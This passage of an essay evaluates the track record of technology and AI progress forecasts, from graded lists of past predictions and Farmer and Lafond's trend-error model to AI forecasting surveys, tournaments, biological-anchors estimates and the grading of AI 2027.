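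Two explanations for the difference from solar seem plausible. The first is that factories make solar panels and batteries by the million and can improve the design with each batch, whereas a reactor is a huge construction project that takes years. The second is that some forecasters have reasons to name an early date, such as a start-up that needs investors or a government that wants to attract an industry. The teams that modelled solar had no such reason, and they worried more about results that looked absurd. We cannot separate the two explanations using these cases, and nuclear power fits both.

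### What happens when someone grades a whole list

Solar and nuclear power are famous cases. To get a fairer sample, a few researchers have graded long lists instead.

Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the 100 innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast for the year 2000 relied on an earlier assessment by Richard Albright. A panel of eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and about 45% counted as accurate. The middle grade, "Not Yet", was for things that might still happen, and it counted as a miss. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers from Kahn and Wiener's wording that they seem to have expected 90 to 95% to come true. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than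 half in the other fields.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts. A forecast succeeded only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. Turing's fifty-year forecast would have succeeded only if the actual wait had been between 35 and 65 years. In the study, 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

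Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, then led a larger one on forecasts of ten years or more, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and established the outcomes of 435. The forecasts covered economics, population and energy as well as technology. Those that extended a trend were more accurate than those that relied on expert opinion, and all methods beat an uninformed guess.

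*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest marks for forecasts. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some from a war novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them.

| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result | Direction of timing errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
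| Albright | 100 | Judges rated it "Okay" or better on average | About 45% | No figure |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast interval | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Too early as often as too late |
| Mullins | 423 | Same rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | Better than an uninformed guess | Too early as often as too late |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Working system somewhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average | No figure |

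The gap between 14% and 76% probably comes more from the scoring rules than from the forecasters. Kott and Perconti's rule checked only whether a system existed by the predicted date, so it could not detect forecasts that were too slow. A forecast got full marks even if the system arrived fifteen years early, which the 30% rule counted as a failure.

Kott and Perconti also counted the forecasts that had at least named a promising line of research, and found 72 out of 81, or 89%. That is higher than the 76%, as one would expect if the direction is easier to get right than the date. But the test was easy to pass. A forecast passed if its field had made significant progress and still attracted research money, and few kinds of military research would fail that. Fye and colleagues give better evidence for the same distinction. They found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would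 happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The reviews agree that forecasts about computing were more accurate than most. In Kott and Perconti's list, forecasts about sensors, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. Albright attributed this to steady trends in the price and power of computers, which were already visible in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious.

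Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters placed events too early about as often as too late, which suggests that technology forecasts in general do not lean towards optimism or pessimism. However, Mullins defined the timing error as the actual date minus the forecast date, which cannot be calculated for events that have not happened yet. Forecasts of such events were too early if their dates have passed, and leaving them out of the count would make forecasters look less optimistic than they were. Mullins also could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts, and these may have differed from the rest. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, found its results "difficult to learn from".

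### A trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond worked out a way to calculate how far off a new forecast might be when it extends a trend in costs. Planners need to know this in advance, and grading old forecasts shows only how often people were wrong.

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. In their model the logarithm follows a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

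The drift μ is the average yearly change, and is negative if the cost is falling. The shock n(t) is a random number with mean zero and variance K². Shocks last, so if a factory fire raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level. Fitting an ordinary trend line through the data instead assumes that each year's deviation is temporary and the cost soon returns to the line.

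Someone who has seen m yearly changes can estimate the drift by their average, which is just the total change divided by m:

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

To forecast h years ahead, they add h years of estimated drift to the latest value, which gives y(t) + hμ̂. The actual value will be y(t) + hμ plus the h shocks still to come. Subtracting one from the other leaves

error = h(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+h)

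The future shocks are independent and each has variance K², so together they contribute hK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the error in the drift by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from chance variation after the forecast, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate exactly. The second comes from not knowing the rate. When h equals m, the two terms are equal, so a ten-year forecast from ten years of data has twice the variance it would have if the forecaster knew the true rate. In general, not knowing the rate accounts for h/(h + m) of the variance, which is 80% for a forecast twenty years ahead from five years of data.

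The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, which matters when there are few data points. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With only five yearly changes, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K².

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then. They had costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

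They traced the excess to shocks that spill over from one year into the next, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. To correct for this, they added one parameter, the same for all technologies, and chose its value to match the size of the observed errors. The corrected model also matched the spread of the errors. Estimating the spillover from the individual cost records gave a much lower value, so the correction may also be compensating for other faults in the model. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

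The study also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology whose cost halves every year would have a K of about 0.55. With five years of data, the basic formula's 95% interval for a five-year forecast would then extend a factor of 30 in either direction.

### A worked example

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly price changes. The logarithm of the price changed by an average of −0.10 per year, with a standard deviation (K) of 0.15. A forecast of the 2025 price has a horizon (h) of 12 years.

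The median forecast for the price in 2025 is 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about $0.25. The basic formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (12 + 144/33), or 0.37. Allowing for the spillover between years raises the variance to about 0.67, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of five. The price should therefore lie between $0.05 and $1.23.

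By 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around $0.10 per watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That price was within the forecast's uncertainty interval, but the median forecast didn't reach it until about 2037, some 12 years too late.

With only five years of data, the interval would have been much wider. Even if the forecaster knew K, the factor from the basic formula would rise from 3.3 to 6.5, and uncertainty about the rate would account for 71% of the variance instead of 27%.

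### When the rate itself changes

In this model, yearly growth varies around a constant μ, so a longer record always gives a better estimate. Suppose instead that μ shifts by δ just after the forecast and stays at its new value. The forecast is then off by a further hδ, which adds h²δ² to the squared error. This term doesn't depend on m, so more past data won't reduce it.

Solar module prices have fallen by about 0.20 a year on the logarithmic scale since 2013, twice the old rate. In the model, this is a run of lucky shocks around an unchanged drift of 0.10, but a doubling of the drift would fit the same twelve years of prices just as well. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for the next twelve years.

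The rate could also take a small random step every year. If each step has variance s², the steps add roughly s²h³/3 to the forecast's variance, an amount that eventually exceeds both terms in the formula. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a changing drift can make errors grow faster than their model predicts, but they point out that the formula matched the errors even though the historical data contain several clear breaks in trend. They also found that errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to 16 years, as one would expect if rates were mostly stable.

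That is decent evidence about the average technology on their list, but weaker evidence about any particular one. They also chose the list with hindsight, dropping 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster at the start of the nuclear age could not have known to exclude it.

Forecasting from production instead of time does not solve the problem. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed a simple trend over time. When one method was too optimistic,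 the other nearly always was too, and by a similar amount.

The cost of reaching orbit is one example. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that a statistical test suggests faster progress since 2010, relative to the amount launched. Its central forecast is that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming the total payload sent to orbit keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. Forecasters have to decide whether to include data from before 2010. If the rate of progress has changed, including the earlier data pulls the estimate towards the old rate. But if it hasn't, hardly anything is gained by leaving out those years, which discards most of the data and makes the h²/m term larger.

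## How did surveys and tournaments since 2021 compare with what AI did?

Since 2021, several research groups have asked large numbers of people for dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress. Unlike collections of famous predictions, these exercises count every reply. Forecasters in most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. However, they did well on some questions, and a few of the misses depend heavily on how the organisers measured the outcome.

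### Exam scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, competing for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test whether a program can recognise what happens in short videos and classify small images altered to mislead it.

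| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. It reached 50.3% in the first year, almost three years earlier than they expected. Small prizes probably don't explain the miss. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

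The timing of the deadline explains some of the forecasting error. Google published the record MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a score moves in jumps like this, one reading is weak evidence about the rate of progress. The next year's result was more convincing. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times what the forecasters had first expected for that date.

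Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 2023 in July 2022. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result of 86.4% was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters had another chance to update that summer, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

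He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. For MATH, he had listed several ways in which scores might improve and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points by his count. He guesses that a larger model with better training and more data added about 11 points, that training on step-by-step solutions added 8, and that the new model lost one because it saw less mathematical text than Minerva. He had anticipated most of this, but forgot that developers would use more data as well as build a bigger model.

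It is less clear how AI researchers compared with professional forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes the contest as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. But nobody collected expert forecasts in the first year, and Steinhardt based his low opinion of them on hallway conversations. A year later, he looked at formal forecasts and judged the experts better than the superforecasters, although probably too confident about extreme outcomes.

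### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those formal forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

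The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
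| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on progress in language models, so they weren't independent. The chance of all four could therefore be as high as the lowest single figure, which was only 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

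Some of the superforecasters' error came from misjudging AI's current level rather than its rate of progress. In their first round of MATH forecasts for 2024, their 95th percentile was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already reached. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing the Minerva result, which came out close to that round's deadline. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

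Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

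In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists may have known something the superforecasters did not, but the same pattern would appear if specialists were optimistic about whatever they worked on.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was weakly better than assuming no change but no better than extending the trend.

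This result covers much more than AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules work well for both. Assuming no change would have given a very poor forecast of the MATH score.

Extending a trend worked well in a later forecast about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared AI models with superforecasters by Brier score, the average squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, and the models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that rate continued, the models would draw level in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level, as de Neufville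 (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. That was a few months earlier than projected, although "level" here meant statistically indistinguishable, which is easier to achieve than an equal score.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate group forecast since 2021 came from people who already expected very fast progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict several measures of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

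Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the organisers. In the table below, a score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert, and annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
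| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

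The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors roughly cancelled out in the overall median.

Many respondents gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts that were unrelated to the pace of progress. They thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that a model was dangerous. Others said the tasks looked hard, without checking how fast scores on similar tests had risen. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some respondents guessed too high. They predicted a score close to 90%, arguing that scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to rise steeply. Scores stopped short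 of that, even though Epoch AI found that at least one of the models it tested had solved each of 87% of the problems. These respondents had underestimated how hard it is for a single model to solve the last problems.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome with 80% probability. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, about 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly too cautious. The figure was 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue.

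The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The three companies together earned almost twice the median forecast, though part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Respondents who explained their answers often assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They had much less past data for revenue than for benchmarks.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks and 65% for autonomous action, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but that rating rose too. Many argued that AI would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, which was probably right, but OpenAI's rules also required a higher rating if a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training.

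Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate on average, by an amount that could easily be chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. A good one-year record on benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to trust.

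### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

People who follow an AI newsletter are not typical of those who study AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader project. Every month, 339 experts from universities, industry and policy institutes answer new questions, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected.

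The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 attempted only 15 problems, so the experts had expected AI to solve about two, and it solved five. One objection to the institute's reading is that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those that some AI could already solve. Scores still kept rising, and the best result by the end of 2025 was 53%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

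Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, faster progress than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

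In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AI's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. This is a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The best model then had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, that was already most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected, and slightly more than the public expected.

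The experts' forecast looks like an extension of an old trend. To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, the horizon would have to double about every 7 months, METR's older estimate. At its newer estimate of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. (METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The experts' answer to a related question implies a much slower rate. They gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would take about one and a quarter doublings, each lasting about two and a half years or more. The median expert seems to have expected the trend to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply. Superforecasters expected the 8-hour mark in 2028, and the public in 2037.

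Nine months of unexpectedly fast progress changed the panel's long-run views only slightly. Members rated how important AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small change may be reasonable, since benchmark scores rising faster than expected do not show how much AI will change society.

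### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2016. By Todd's account, their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars.

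AI solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

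The researchers had expected to wait more than 29 years, but it took 21 months. Their forecast was about 17 times the actual time, compared with about 5 times for the 1997 forecast that Go would take a century.

The expert panel's forecast was closer, but still far too slow. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Bazir reports that they put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between those figures crosses 50% in about 2037, some 17 years before the researchers' median. The panel's question was easier, because substantial help counted, and its members had also seen AI perform at gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad that July.

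A 20% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens early. But spreading the panel's 20% evenly over the years to 2030 gives only about a 4% or 5% chance for the first year, when the event happened. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, the top quartile was at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Someone who saw only the median would have missed how many of them thought an AI solution likely.

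Mathematicians were just as surprised. After OpenAI released solutions to more than a hundred open problems on 6 October 2026, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". People who choose to send in a reaction may be more astonished than their colleagues, so these responses are weaker evidence than a survey taken beforehand.

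Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted such results. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". It was a good forecast, but choosing one person after he turned out to be right brings back the selection problem that surveys avoid.

### Todd's scoring of forecasters, company leaders and himself

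In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. In his view, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, but Todd calls their error small. He suggests that a reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

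Whether a delay of up to a year is small depends on how one measures it. It matters little for many plans, but if something forecast to take six months takes 18, the ratio of forecast to actual time is 0.33, not much better than the 0.25 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction. Todd also puts the scenario *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

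Todd's ranking is a judgement, since the panel's members answered set questions while company leaders chose what to predict and how vaguely to word it. The order also varies with the question. For example, superforecasters predicted a later date than experts did for the Olympiad, but a date two years earlier for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of 8 hours.

He graded his own forecasts fairly strictly. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks about three of the article's rough projections for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of the five formal forecasts he scored from the panel were inside his ranges. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too slow.

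His forecast of an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 still looked good in October. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also correctly expected little visible effect on economic output or employment so far.

Todd gives two main reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. If the old trend doubles every 7 months and the new one every 3.6, then over 18 months the first gives about 6-fold growth and the second 32-fold, with a midpoint of about 14-fold on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who picks that midpoint will be wrong by a factor of 2.3 whichever trend continues. This is a sensible hedge for someone who can't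 tell which trend will continue, so the miss alone does not show that Todd reasoned badly. But he also admits that he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

The other reason was that he misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a gain of two points, comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%.

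Scores level off near 100%, so the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) are a better measure over the whole range. On FrontierMath, the odds were about 0.02 when the best score was 2% in late 2024, 0.67 at 40% a year later, and 16 at 94% in September 2026. They rose about 33-fold in the first year and 23-fold in the next nine months. By that measure, progress was fast but fairly steady, and perhaps accelerated slightly. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

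He underestimated progress in mathematics for a different reason. He had given a 7% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He did not expect scores on FrontierMath to approach their ceiling so soon, and he thought there might be a long gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. There turned out to be hardly any gap. By September 2026 AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, and that same month it solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

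## What went wrong in forecasts built from models of AI progress?

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They estimate how capable AI is now, how capable it has to become and how fast it is improving. If the forecast fails, anyone can check each estimate to find which was wrong.

### How a level and a rate give a date

Call the starting level L₀, the required level R and the growth factor per year g. The wait in years is then

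T = log(R / L₀) / log(g)

If AI has to improve by a factor of 10¹² and improves tenfold every year, it will take 12 years. A tenfold error in the starting level or the required level moves the date by one year, but if AI improves 3.6-fold a year instead, it will take almost 22 years.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of calculation in a report on "biological anchors". The report gave a central date in the 2050s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.

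Cotra measured the level of AI by the computation used to train it. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. To estimate how many AGI would need, Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one added up the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. Cotra measured the rate of progress by the growth in "effective compute", which combines higher spending, cheaper hardware and algorithms that need less computation for the same result.

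Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with figures for 2020 to 2025 that John Crox took from Epoch AI. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not hostile to such models.

| Input | Assumption | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation required for AGI | Weighted average of the biological comparisons | Still unknown |
| Spending and hardware price | About 2.8-fold growth a year in computation | Close to the assumption |
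| Length of training runs | Left out | Raised growth in computation to 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

(The 2.8 is the assumed total of 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

Alexander puts the distance to AGI in the model at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at the assumed rates and 12 at the actual ones. Correcting only the growth in physical computation shortens the wait to 18 years, while correcting only algorithmic progress shortens it to 13. This is a simplification, because Cotra had growth slow down in later decades, which pushed the central date beyond 2042, but it shows that most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress.

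Cotra's main source for that parameter was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The computation this took fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra reduced the figure to about 1.3, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model, which nobody had yet trained.

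On a logarithmic scale, that reduction accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest of the gap was already in the source. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one. Her forecast was still too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explained at the time that the range was too narrow because the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in hardware prices instead of ranges. In the simplified calculation, letting algorithmic growth vary between 1.3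 and 3.0 would have given a wait of 13 to 22 years.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. With Crox's corrected inputs, Davidson's version gives 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what people expect today, but that only shows that two forecasts agree. We can check the model's rates against data from 2020 to 2025, but it is too early to check its date.

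### The level nobody could measure

Forecasters have records of spending and hardware prices, but none of how much computation AGI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that the biological comparisons had no known connection to that amount. He also expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. In a review of the report, Lin argued that the total computation evolution used to produce intelligence can serve as an upper limit only if researchers can describe a set of possible designs that contains a suitable one and can search it efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

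Alexander replies that the choice of anchor made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, barely changes the result. He admits that this may have been luck.

The formula partly supports him. At the actual growth rate, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about three years, while the error in algorithmic progress moved it by about nine. But this defence assumes that some amount of compute would be enough. If current methods could never produce AGI, R would be infinite and no growth rate would give a date. Progress since 2020 makes that less likely, because scaling up has kept working. Developers did find one important new method around 2024, training models to reason at length before they answer, and time horizons then began to grow faster. Cotra's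 model had no parameter for it. People still dispute whether it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure may have settled the conclusion in advance. In that case, if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, the forecasters would have changed other parts of the model to keep the date reasonable. There is no direct evidence for this, but the risk is greatest for a parameter that nobody can measure, because a forecaster can change it without contradicting any data.

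### *AI 2027* and its grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed story of the next few years, with many numbers that readers could check later. In the story, AI takes over coding completely early in 2027, and by the end of that year there is superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at almost every mental task. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because their distributions had a long tail of late dates.

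In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They divided actual progress by predicted progress on each measure and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. They consider the averages over categories of predictions, which ranged from 58% to 66%, more informative than the mean (75%) or median (84%) of the individual predictions.

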